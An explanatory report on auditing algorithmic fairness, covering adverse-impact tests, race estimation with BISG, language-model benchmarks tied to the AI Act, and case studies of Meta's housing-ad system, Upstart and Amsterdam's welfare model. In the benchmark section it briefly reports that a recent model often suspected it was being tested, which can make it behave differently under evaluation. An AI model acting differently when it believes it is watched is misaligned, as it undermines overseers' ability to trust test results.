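The ratio measures the size of a difference, and z measures how hard that difference is to attribute to chance. At rates of 30 and 40 percent, the difference becomes statistically significant at about 175 applicants per group.

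An early machine-learning paper, *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), defined disparate impact by the 80 percent ratio alone, without a test of statistical significance. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) objects that this mistakes a rule of thumb for the legal concept, and argues that a significance test should provide the first evidence. That would protect small employers from accusations based on a few decisions. But with 20,000 applicants per group and selection rates near one half, a gap of one percentage point is significant, so a very large employer could hardly avoid failing the test.

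An assessor can require both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant gap before finding adverse impact. Under that rule, the hiring screen passes in its first year because the gap is not significant. If the assessor adds a second year's applicants, and the screen and the selection rates stay the same, z rises to 2.1 and the screen fails.

### One vendor, many jobs

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied this double test to software from pymetrics, which scores job applicants on how they play online games. The data covered 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes.

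US guidance applies the test to each job, so the researchers also tested positions separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 17.6 percent showed adverse impact against those applicants. Some of these failures must be due to chance because there were so many tests, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the failures to 5 percent. After the correction, 10.6 percent of positions still failed. Black applicants had sent about a quarter of their applications to those positions.

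With the correction, whether an employer passes depends on how many others the researchers tested at the same time. A position could fail when tested alone but pass when tested as one of 772. Bommasani and colleagues use the corrected figure for their main result but note that the uncorrected figure may matter just as much for enforcement, since an agency can investigate a single employer.

Pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from every model before release. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers examined seven models and found that training had constrained them to avoid adverse impact. The later failures may have occurred because the applicants for a job differed from the people whose data pymetrics used to check the model.

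Adverse impact remains hard to judge in positions with few applicants. With 30 applicants in each group and selection rates near one half, a gap must reach about 25 percentage points to be statistically significant. Only 40 percent of pymetrics applicants reported their race, which left many positions with too few people to test. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect their count of positions with adverse impact to be too low. The share of such positions could still be higher or lower than 10.6 percent if applicants who reported their race differ from those who did not.

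### Which groups, and which outcomes

The choice of groups can reverse a verdict even when the data are complete. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants in each combination of sex and age, and selects them at these rates:

| | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40% | 44% | 42% |
| Women | 42% | 26% | 34% |
| Both sexes | 41% | 35% | 38% |

Women's rate is 0.81 times men's, and older applicants' rate is 0.85 times younger applicants', so the employer passes the test for both sex and age. But older women's rate is only 0.59 times that of older men, the most successful group, and this gap is significant.

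Broad categories can hide differences too. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that US census data group people of Chinese, Indian, Filipino and Vietnamese origin together as Asian, although they differ in where they live and what they earn. Splitting the category would reveal more but leave fewer people in each group, and the assessor would have to correct for more tests.

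Error rates also depend on who recorded the outcomes. The hiring screen selects 60 percent of the able applicants of each sex when "able" means rated good by a supervisor. Suppose that 50 women did the job well but supervisors gave good ratings to only 40 of them. The screen selects 24 of those 40. A model trained on the ratings would probably select the other ten at the same 10 percent rate as women with poor ratings, which adds one more. It would then select 25 of the 50 able women, or 50 percent, compared with 60 percent of the able men. An assessor who trusts the ratings would report no gap, while one with better evidence of performance would report a gap of ten percentage points. The selection-rate ratio is 0.75 in both cases because it doesn't use the ratings.

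Pymetrics used at least 50 current employees in the role as positive training examples and random profiles from its own database as negative ones. Accuracy on that data measures how well the software recognises people who resemble current staff. An employer whose staff all came from one background could get a high accuracy figure and still learn little about who would do the job well.

### Guessing race from names and addresses

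US lenders must not discriminate by race, but outside mortgage lending they generally may not ask applicants their race. To check for discrimination, regulators and lenders often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Meta also uses BISG to measure who sees its housing advertisements, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

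BISG combines two sets of census figures. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the estimated probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / (the sum of this product over all groups)

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area. Suppose 30 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 70 percent are white. If 0.4 percent of all Black people and 0.1 percent of all white people live in the area, the products of the two shares are 0.0012 for Black and 0.0007 for white, and the probability that a resident with that surname is Black is 0.0012/0.0019, or 63 percent. In an area with 0.1 percent of all Black people and 0.2 percent of all white people, the probability for the same surname is 18 percent.

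BISG works better for some groups than for others. It estimates that someone called Diaz in one Californian postcode is 81 percent likely to be Hispanic and 13 percent likely to be white, according to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024). Black and white Americans share many surnames, largely because of slavery, so their estimates depend mostly on address. As a result, BISG often labels people from racial minorities as white if they live in affluent areas, as *STRATA* (2025) reports. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) also reports that the census undercounts minorities and that its surname files omit many of their rarer names.

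Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, compared estimated with self-reported race for 1.85 million voters in North Carolina. They used a version of the method that also includes first names, and gave each voter the most probable label. The labels were right for 81 percent of voters, but only 65 percent of Black voters were labelled Black, and 32 percent were labelled white. The method mislabelled 7 percent of white voters as Black, and white voters were so numerous that this group made up more than a fifth of everyone labelled Black.

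### How wrong labels change the gap

Mislabelling mixes the groups and so tends to shrink the gap, as in the Colorado example. In the North Carolina data, if one counts only Black and white voters, 77 percent of those with the label "Black" are Black, as are 11 percent of those with the label "white". If a lender approved Black applicants ten points less often than white ones, and the labelling errors had nothing to do with its decisions, the measured gap would be

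10 × (0.77 − 0.11) = 6.6 points

But the errors are often related to the decisions. Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same postcode. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. The mixing effect alone would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but the gap measured with the method's labels was $3.42. Both the labels and the premiums depended on where people lived, so the method sorted voters partly by how expensive insurance was in their neighbourhood. The study used average premiums by postcode, which made location matter more than it would for individual quotes, so the example is better evidence of the error's direction than of its usual size.

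Analysts can use the probabilities directly instead of labels. Someone with a 63 percent probability of being Black then counts as 0.63 of a Black applicant and 0.37 of a white one. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) notes that this causes less error than assigning each person to a single category. The error can still be large. McCartan and colleagues used this method to estimate the gap between Black and white voters in Democratic Party registration, also in North Carolina, and got 24.1 percentage points when the true gap was 54.6.

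Better estimates of race would not necessarily have prevented this. BISG gives a Black voter and a white voter with the same surname and address the same probability, even if the Black voter is much more likely to be a Democrat. McCartan and colleagues prove, for the case of two groups, that the method underestimates a gap whenever one group has the higher rate within every combination of surname and address. Their own method raised the estimate to 48.5 points. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and location, which would be false for an employer that discriminates against certain names.

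*Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) compared BISG with a classification of business loan applicants' race based on their LinkedIn photographs. The photograph-based classification agreed much better with self-reported race. For about 12,000 applicants, the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others was 1.3 percentage points with BISG and 2.3 percentage points with photographs. A regulator that relied on BISG would have missed more than two-fifths of the gap measured with photographs.

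Lenders' own tests may also disagree. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews with people who work on fair lending, found that firms vary widely in how they test for discrimination and look for less discriminatory models.

### Benchmarks for language models

A chatbot has no selection rate, so developers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) were the first to connect such benchmarks systematically to the AI Act. They derived technical requirements from the Act's six ethical principles, chose benchmarks for each where they could, and tested 12 models, most now long out of date. Scores ran from 0 to 1.

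The researchers calculated one overall score by averaging the results over the Act's principles and another by averaging them over the technical requirements, and the two scores differed.

| Model | Average over principles | Average over requirements | Absence of bias | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2-70B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Yi-34B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
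| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.37 |

Yi is ahead of Mixtral on the first average but behind it on the second. The last two columns conflict more sharply. Qwen had one of the best scores for absence of bias but the worst of the 12 models for fairness, while Llama 2-70B was near the bottom for absence of bias and had the best fairness score. The bias benchmarks tested for stereotypes, for example in answers to questions that gave too little information to decide. The fairness benchmarks measured whether a person's sex changed the model's judgement of their income, and whether its recommendations changed with the user's protected characteristics. A provider could truthfully cite whichever result it preferred as evidence of non-discrimination.

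Some scores depended more on the benchmark than on the models. All 12 models scored a perfect 1 for protecting personal data because the test could not detect any memorised personal data in them. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they found no adequate way to test whether models can explain their answers. They also say that nobody can use the scores to determine compliance without official standards.

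Its makers have since rebuilt the suite, partly because the old benchmarks were too easy for newer models, which might also have been trained on the questions. The documentation for the second version, ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI*, warns against comparing new scores with old ones, even on the same benchmark. In some multiple-choice tests, for instance, the old software used the probability the model gave to each option, while the new software uses the answer the model writes. A model might give option B the highest probability but decline to choose when it has to write an answer.

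The second version of the suite lists 27 benchmarks, none of which covers privacy or copyright. Nine measure general capabilities such as coding. The new version keeps the two fairness benchmarks and two of the three bias benchmarks from 2024. INSAIT later used the suite and reported that DeepSeek's models limited toxic content better than the Llama and Qwen models they were based on. This is weak evidence of an improvement, since every model in the 2024 study had already scored at least 0.96 for harmful content.

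The wording of questions also affects scores. One of the 2024 tests added spelling errors, dialect and paraphrases to exam questions and measured how much a model's performance changed. Across this and the other robustness tests, scores ranged from 0.53 for Mistral-7B to 0.90 for GPT-4 Turbo. If a model is sensitive to wording, a bias benchmark with only one wording of each question partly measures the effect of that wording.

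A good score may also fail to predict how the model behaves in use, and such prediction is one of the criteria for construct validity. A model that ignores sex when predicting incomes might still rank CVs with career breaks lower. To find out, an employer has to test it on CVs, with the instructions its recruiters will use. Even a realistic test may not be enough if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that one recent model often suspected this.

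### When developers train towards the metric

Using a metric to choose or train a model makes that metric less reliable as evidence about the model, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a supplier trains 20 hiring screens, all with a true gap of ten points in favour of men. It tests each on a separate sample of 100 women and 100 men and picks the one that scores best for women. On average, the chosen screen will appear to favour women by about 2.5 points, purely by chance. A test on new applicants would, on average, show the ten-point gap again.

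New data can't correct a metric that measures the wrong thing. Greenwald and colleagues mathematically model lenders whose regulator limits the approval gap between racial groups but can only estimate race with an algorithm that uses names and addresses. In the model, the lenders comply by approving more people whom the algorithm rates as likely to be Black, whatever their actual race.

Suppose 100 Black and 250 white people apply for loans, and the lender approves 50 percent of the Black applicants and 60 percent of the white ones. The algorithm labels 75 of the Black applicants and 25 of the white ones as Black, so the measured gap is 6.5 points. If the lender then raises the approval rate by 6.5 points for applicants labelled Black, the measured gap falls to zero. The actual gap only falls from 10 points to 5.8, because the increase excludes a quarter of the Black applicants and includes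 some white ones. A new sample labelled the same way would again show no gap.

The loan data are consistent with this model but don't prove that lenders behave this way. Ordinary labelling errors would also shrink the measured gap, even if no lender tried to influence it. Greenwald and colleagues found that, compared with online lenders, which face lighter regulation, banks tended to look more compliant when measured with BISG than with photographs. Stronger incentives for banks would explain that pattern, but the researchers accept that other explanations are possible.

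Assessors can use separate test data to remove the advantage that a model gains from selection or memorisation, as long as the developer uses the data only once. If the developer adjusts the model after each failure and retests it on the same data, the test data gradually become training data.

Undisclosed tests make it harder to train on the prompts, because the authority publishes the metric and threshold but keeps the prompts secret. The provider then can't check whether the prompts are fair, so an independent reviewer has to. The authority also has to replace the prompts regularly, because a provider that runs the model on its own servers can record every one.

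Using several metrics makes it harder for a provider to pass by exploiting a weakness in one of them. In the lending example, a sample of applicants who reported their own race would expose the remaining 5.8-point gap. But each additional metric adds another chance of a false alarm, and when base rates differ, no useful model can satisfy every fairness metric exactly. The assessor therefore has to decide before the test which metrics the model must pass and which are only for information. Otherwise, the provider can choose after seeing the results.

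## Three real systems tested against numerical fairness criteria

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed with the US Justice Department on the metric and thresholds for its housing advertisements before testing began, and an outside reviewer checked the results. Upstart, an online lending company, let a monitor look for fairer versions of its credit model, but the two could not agree on how much accuracy to give up. Amsterdam chose its own fairness criteria for a model that screened welfare applications, and abandoned the model after a trial.

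### Housing advertisements on Meta's platforms

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience and a budget, and Meta's software selects who in that audience sees the ad, favouring people it predicts will respond. An ad for a flat can therefore go mostly to white users, or mostly to men, even if the advertiser didn't ask for that.

The government alleged that this violated the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing by race, sex and several other characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled in June 2022. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. It also promised to build a "variance reduction system" (VRS) to bring the mix of people shown a housing ad closer to the mix of people eligible to see it.

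The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defined what to measure but did not set limits. Meta had to report on its tests every month while the two sides negotiated, and the agreement would have lapsed if they had not settled on numbers. They agreed on the limits in January 2023.

### How the agreement measures a gap

The eligible audience consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw in that time, so someone who saw 300 ads has three times the weight of someone who saw 100. Each display of an ad is called an impression. A group's eligible share is its share of all those past impressions, and its delivered share is its share of the impressions of the ad in question. Then

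variance = ½ × (sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|)

Variance here means the smallest fraction of the ad's impressions that would have to go to a different group for the two mixes to match, not variance in the usual statistical sense. The formula halves the sum because moving one impression changes two groups' shares.

Suppose a housing ad has the following audience.

| Group | Eligible share | Delivered share | Difference |
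|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
| White | 50% | 58% | 8 points |
| Other | 10% | 12% | 2 points |

The differences add up to 20 points, so the variance is 10 percent, just within the looser of the agreement's two limits. But African American users received 60 percent of their eligible share, while white users received 116 percent of theirs. The ad would fail a test based on the ratio of those two figures, like the four-fifths rule, because the ratio is about 0.52.

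The metric is least sensitive to the exclusion of small groups. If a group makes up 8 percent of the eligible audience and the software never shows it the ad, the variance can be as low as 8 percent, and the ad would still pass.

The baseline also depends on Meta's earlier ad delivery, which is a weakness. If there are equal numbers of men and women but women saw 60 percent of all ads in the past month, the system's target is to give women 60 percent of the impressions. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the civil rights organisation Upturn, argues that a fairness target should not depend on earlier delivery.

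### The targets

The agreement doesn't require every ad to stay within a limit. It requires a certain share of ads, called the coverage, to do so in each four-month period. For variance by sex, the final target for ads with more than 1,000 impressions is

share of ads with variance ≤ 10% must be at least 91.7%

A second target applies at 5 percent, and separate targets apply to estimated race. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out three increasingly strict stages in a letter to the court. The table gives the first and last stages, followed by results for two later periods.

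| Limit on variance | Target, April 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, January–April 2024 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods, but the margin for race at the start of 2024 was only about two points. The letter does not explain the choice of 5 and 10 percent or the coverage figures. Since the parties negotiated while Meta was testing the system, the targets probably reflect what Meta could achieve more than any view of how much discrimination the law tolerates.

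Slightly lower targets apply to the larger set of ads with at least 300 impressions, and chance alone is a good reason for this. If an eligible audience is half male and half female and the software delivers 300 impressions at random, the variance will exceed 5 percent about one time in 12. With 1,000 impressions, that will happen less than one time in 500. These figures treat each impression as an independent draw, and repeated showings to the same people would make results for small ads even more erratic.

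The targets do not limit how far an ad may exceed the variance limit. Up to 19 percent of the ads with more than 1,000 impressions may exceed the 10 percent limit for race, and an ad with a variance of 60 percent counts the same as one with 11 percent.

### A trained module that changes the bids

Each time a user could see an ad, Meta holds an auction among the ads that target that user. An ad's score in the auction is

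total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The action rate is the predicted chance that the user does what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Meta normally sets the bid as well, within the advertiser's budget. The VRS multiplies the bid by another number. Suppose the bid is 2, the action rate is 0.05 and the quality score is 0.02. The total is 2 × 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12, and the ad loses to a rival ad with a total of 0.13. If the VRS multiplies the bid by 1.3, the total rises to 0.15 and the ad wins.

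Imana and colleagues describe how the system chooses the direction of the change:

1. After the ad has run for a while, the software counts its impressions by sex and estimated race, and adds random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy.
2. It calculates the variance from the noisy counts.
3. When the next user becomes available, a machine-learning module receives the latest variance and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarises the user.
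4. The module raises or lowers the bid, depending on which it predicts will reduce the variance.
5. The software repeats the measurement as more impressions accumulate.

This resembles the adjustable multiplier in constrained training, since only a larger gap leads to a correction. But Meta makes the correction in the auction, while the ad is running, so it doesn't have to build the limit into the model that predicts clicks. The module learned from past data which adjustments reduce the variance.

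The module never receives an individual user's race or sex, so it can shift the racial mix only if the embedding carries information that correlates with race, for example through the pages a user likes. Keeping the label out of the input therefore protects privacy better than it prevents the system from distinguishing between groups.

Advertisers have to declare housing ads, and Meta refuses to run any undeclared ones it detects. Those it doesn't detect are left out of the calculation, so the agreement requires Meta to report how often its detection misses a housing ad or wrongly flags another kind.

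### What the reviewer could check

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, verified the results. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, and the Justice Department consented. The agreement required the reviewer to have expertise in algorithmic fairness and not to have been hired by either side on the matter before.

Guidehouse received the eligible and delivered impressions by group for each housing ad, calculated the variance and coverage itself, and compared the results with Meta's figures. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (Guidehouse, 2024), which covers May to August 2024, reports that all eight figures matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the accuracy of the underlying counts. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no ads of its own and had no access to Meta's internal data or cost information.

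To try to fill part of this gap, Guidehouse created artificial users and ads covering ten days and had Meta run them through the sampling process it uses for real ads. The sampling matters because Meta measures only about 6,000 users per ad rather than the whole eligible audience and, because of storage limits, doesn't keep the rest.

The samples had the right mix of sexes and estimated races, but using them made Meta's results look very slightly worse. In the artificial data, 53.5 percent of ads with at least 300 impressions were within 5 percent on race when Guidehouse used the full audience, compared with 52.9 percent when it used Meta's samples. Random error in the baseline usually widens a small gap, so it pushes some ads over the 5 percent limit.

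Small samples are more of a concern. Guidehouse treats 385 users as the minimum because this gives a margin of error of five percentage points, but that margin is as large as the stricter limit. For an audience that is half women, a sample of 385 could put the share of women at 45 or 55 percent, so an ad with no real gap could appear to have a variance of 5 percent. With 6,000 users, the margin is about 1.3 points. Few ads depended on the 385-user minimum, because Meta's software returned at least three-quarters of the requested sample more than 99.9 percent of the time.

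While investigating the results from the artificial data, Meta also found that its sampling software was returning too few users for some ads, and it replaced the software on 16 January 2024. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (June 2024), which covers January to April, adds that Meta had left out some ads that advertisers had labelled both as housing and as another category, such as credit. Guidehouse repeated the calculation with those ads included, and Meta still met the targets.

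Race was the least certain part of the measurement. Meta estimates it with BISG and assigns a person to a group when the estimated probability reaches 50 percent. Guidehouse found that the results changed with this cut-off but accepted 50 percent as standard practice. The VRS and the compliance figures infer race the same way, so an error in the method affects both, and the reviewer can't detect it by recalculating the figures.

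According to Meta, the privacy noise increases the measured variance on average, which would make the targets harder to meet. But the software doesn't allow a noisy count to fall below zero, and Guidehouse notes that this can lower the variance of ads with few impressions. Imana and colleagues object that Meta's public documents don't specify the amount of noise, so any discrepancy an outsider finds could be attributed to it.

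### Thirty-six paired experiments

Imana and colleagues tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as housing, which switched the VRS on, and once without the label, and compared who saw it. Meta might have rejected unlabelled copies of real housing ads, so they used six other ads, for a hair product, golf, two universities, an insurance product and a financial service. They expected the hair product ad to reach mostly Black women and the golf ad to reach mostly white men.

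The audiences came from North Carolina's public voter records, which include race and sex. Each list contained 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it reports their region. The researchers therefore took Black voters from some regions and white voters from others, and inferred race from the regional figures. With six ads, two characteristics and three sets of voters, they had 36 pairs. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions.

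Without the VRS, the variance exceeded 10 percent in all 18 experiments by race. With it, the variance was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. The experiments by sex are much less informative, because the variance was already below 5 percent for 15 of those 18 ads without the VRS.

The race result is valuable because it uses the race in voter records instead of Meta's estimates. But the researchers couldn't see the racial mix of the eligible audience, so in its place they used the average mix across the ads that ran with the VRS, which was 42 percent Black and 58 percent white. If the system had steered every ad towards the same wrong mix, this method would not have revealed it. That is less likely because about 43 percent of the users were Black when Meta matched the voter lists to accounts. The comparison also assumes that the housing label affects delivery only by switching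 on the VRS.

On average, ads with the VRS reached 9.82 percent fewer people and cost 12.02 percent more per person reached. Meta doesn't tell advertisers about the adjustments to their bids, so they can't see what the VRS costs them.

Showing the ad to fewer people overall might be acceptable if the group that had missed out gained. That mostly did not happen for the hair product, which ran in six of the pairs. In four pairs both groups saw the ad less with the VRS, and in a fifth one group lost a lot without a matching gain for the other. Critics call this levelling down. Suppose an ad reaches 600 Black and 400 white people, and a correction changes this to 390 of each. The gap disappears, but white users are slightly worse off and Black users much worse off.

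Levelling down is possible because the agreement limits only the mix of viewers. A second constraint could prevent it:

impressions with the correction ≥ impressions without it

Imana and colleagues suggest adding such a requirement, or having Meta share the cost through its prices. Meta would then have to estimate how many impressions each ad would have received without the VRS, which it could do by leaving a random sample of ads uncorrected.

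They also tried a simpler method on another 36 pairs. Instead of one $20 campaign with the VRS, they ran four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person. A balanced audience therefore doesn't have to cost as much as it does with the VRS.

Splitting the budget equally doesn't guarantee equal impressions, and each additional characteristic multiplies the number of campaigns. Advertisers rarely know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to divide people by estimated race. A separate budget for each race also makes the use of race explicit, which is harder to defend in US law than a correction that never receives anyone's race.

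### Ways to meet the targets without reaching more people

The agreement counts impressions, and one person can account for many of them. Imana and colleagues give an extreme case in which an ad for a flat appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman. Each sex receives half the impressions, so if the eligible audience is also balanced, the variance is zero. Yet only one woman has seen the ad, compared with 100 men. Measuring reach, the number of different people who see the ad, would show the difference, and Meta already reports reach to advertisers.

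Coverage has a similar flaw, because an ad with a million impressions counts no more than one with a thousand. Meta may leave 19 percent of the larger ads above the 10 percent limit for race, and it could choose the biggest ones. Imana and colleagues sampled about 33,000 political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total, and found that the largest 19 percent accounted for 78.9 percent of impressions. At the 5 percent limit, where Meta may exempt 39 percent of ads, the largest 39 percent accounted for 90.3 percent.

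These figures describe what the rule permits, and the researchers had no evidence that Meta used the loophole. They also assumed that housing ads vary in size as much as political ads do. Guidehouse's results are slight evidence against Meta having used it, since coverage was higher among ads with more than 1,000 impressions than when smaller ads were included. A longer run gives the system more time to correct itself. But an average over all ads above 1,000 impressions could still hide poor results among the few with millions.

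A regulator could close this gap without new data. Guidehouse already receives the number of impressions for each ad, so it could calculate the share of impressions, not just the share of ads, that falls within the limit. Imana and colleagues recommend a related fix, setting separate coverage targets for small and large advertisers.

The targets also omit several characteristics. In *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness*, Austin (2022), a lawyer and vice president at Meta, wrote that the new method would match audiences by age as well as by sex and estimated race, but the agreement's targets cover only sex and race. Ebadolahi notes that the targets also omit disability, national origin, and combinations such as race and sex together.

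### Job and credit ads, where no target applied

Meta also promised to use the method for job and credit ads, although the settlement did not require it. Imana and colleagues tested this by running the hair product ad under each label, with three different audiences.

| Label on the ad | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| None (VRS off) | 60–65% |
| Credit or employment | 55–60% |
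| Housing | 43–44% |

The credit and employment versions had a variance of roughly 13 to 18 percent, measured against the estimated eligible share of 42 percent. All of them were above the 10 percent limit for housing and closer to the result with no correction. The audience and the ad were the same under each label, so the difference most likely comes from looser settings where no agreement bound the company, though a test of one product in one state can't establish how Meta treats every job ad. Meta had not published a target for these ads, so nobody outside the company could tell whether they met it.

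Even for housing, a missed target had limited consequences. If Meta missed a target in one period, it had to explain the cause and how it planned to fix it. The parties could start the dispute procedure only after misses in two consecutive periods, and the procedure required at least 60 days of talks before the government could go to court.

The court's oversight was set to end on 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, published when the targets took effect. Meta's duties to run the VRS, meet the targets and report on them last only for the agreement's term, as does the government's promise not to sue over the same allegations. Unless the parties extended the term, Meta has been free since that date to loosen the limits for housing or switch the system off, and no reviewer would report the change. Claims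 under state and local law remain possible outside the agreement. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* describes a separate case in which a court in Washington, D.C., ruled against Meta and called the conduct "archetypal" discrimination.

### Upstart and the search for a fairer credit model

Upstart's software predicts whether people will repay a loan, and banks use it to approve applicants and set interest rates. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that Upstart's use of education data could make loans more expensive for graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to have Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, independently monitor its lending.

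The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a substantially lower rate than white applicants. A lender can justify such a gap if the model predicts repayment well, but the lender may still be liable under disparate impact law if another model would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity. Lawyers call that other model a less discriminatory alternative.

Looking for one turns the usual training problem around. Instead of minimising the loss while limiting the disparity, the search can be written as

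minimise disparity(x) subject to loss(x) ≤ loss(current model) + τ

Here τ is the amount of predictive performance the lender has to give up. If τ is zero, only a model that predicts at least as well as the current one qualifies. Fairer models that meet this standard sometimes exist, because many different models can predict almost equally well and ordinary training does not select for fairness. A larger τ makes more models eligible, and some of them will have smaller disparities.

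The monitor found candidate models with smaller disparities, but they predicted somewhat less well. Its final report, in March 2024, recorded an impasse with Upstart over whether this loss was small enough to accept. The monitor wanted to account for statistical uncertainty, so that a difference in performance too small to distinguish from chance would not rule out an alternative. Upstart did not accept this as a reason to adopt a model that scored lower.

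Suppose the current model mispredicts 10.0 percent of 20,000 test loans and the alternative mispredicts 10.2 percent. The margin of error on each figure is about 0.4 points, so the alternative's error rate is well within the margin around the current model's. A lender could reply that 10.2 percent is still the best estimate of the alternative's error rate. On a million loans, a true difference of 0.2 points would mean 2,000 more wrong predictions. Small losses of accuracy could also add up if the lender accepted one each time it updated the model.

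The monitor's result also depends on the size of the test set. With two million test loans, the margin would be about 0.04 points, and the same alternative would fail. A lender with a lot of data would therefore have less obligation to choose a fairer model than a lender with little data, although the cost per loan is the same. Comparing both models on the same loans gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them than comparing two separate margins.

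The parties could avoid this by setting the limit in money. They could agree, for example, that the lender must accept an alternative that lowers expected profit by no more than 1 percent. They would then be arguing openly about what a smaller disparity is worth, which statistical uncertainty can't determine. Disparate impact law doesn't state a figure either, and the monitor could recommend a model but not impose one.

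### Amsterdam's model for welfare applications

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications for staff to investigate for possible errors or fraud. The city wanted to avoid repeating earlier Dutch scandals, in which authorities used algorithms that wrongly targeted families with a migrant background. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in a joint investigation in 2025.

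The city left characteristics such as nationality and sex out of the model's inputs, then tested whether the model still treated groups differently. The main concern was wrongful flags, in which the model selected applicants for investigation who had done nothing wrong. The first version wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. It had learned from past investigations, which reflected staff decisions about whom to investigate.

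To correct this, the developers reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more and others for less. One standard version of the method gives each case in group a with outcome y the weight

w = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

Suppose the records contain 500 migrants and 500 other applicants, and investigators found a problem in 300 of the migrants' cases and 200 of the others'. Each migrant case with a problem gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 0.83, and each one without a problem gets 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.25. The two weights are reversed for the other applicants. After weighting, cases with a problem make up half of each group's total weight, so migrant background is no longer correlated with problems in the training data.

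Reweighting changes only the training data. It does not limit how often the finished model wrongly flags someone, so the developers still have to test it. In Amsterdam the tests looked good, and in 2023 the city tried the model on real applications.

In the pilot the model was biased again, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. It was also no better than the city's staff at picking out problem cases, and the city ended the project.

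The reversal is consistent with the experiments on census data, where fairness in training carried over only partly to new cases. New applicants can differ from the people the city investigated in the past, and a correction that suits one population can overshoot in another. A pilot also has far fewer wrongful flags than applications, so chance may explain part of the difference.

Wrongful flags are also hard to measure in practice, because the city learns whether an application was sound only if someone investigates it. To find out what the model missed, staff would have to investigate a random sample of the people it did not flag. Most of them would have done nothing wrong, so this would impose some of the same burden that the model was supposed to reduce.

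### Who set the limit, who measured and what followed

| System | Who set the limit | Who measured | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, housing ads | Meta and the Justice Department, by negotiation | Meta, with Guidehouse repeating the calculation | Meta met the targets in both periods from January to August 2024 |
| Meta, job and credit ads | Meta alone, without publishing it | Outside researchers, with one ad | Variance stayed above the housing limit, and no duty required a correction |
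| Upstart | Nobody; the parties disagreed | An independent monitor | The dispute ended in an impasse |
| Amsterdam | The city | The city, in tests and a pilot | The city abandoned the model |

Meta's ad system changed most where a court could enforce a numerical target. Meta used the same method for job and credit ads but did much less there. The target also determined what improved. Meta balanced impressions, as it had agreed to do, but fewer people saw the ads.

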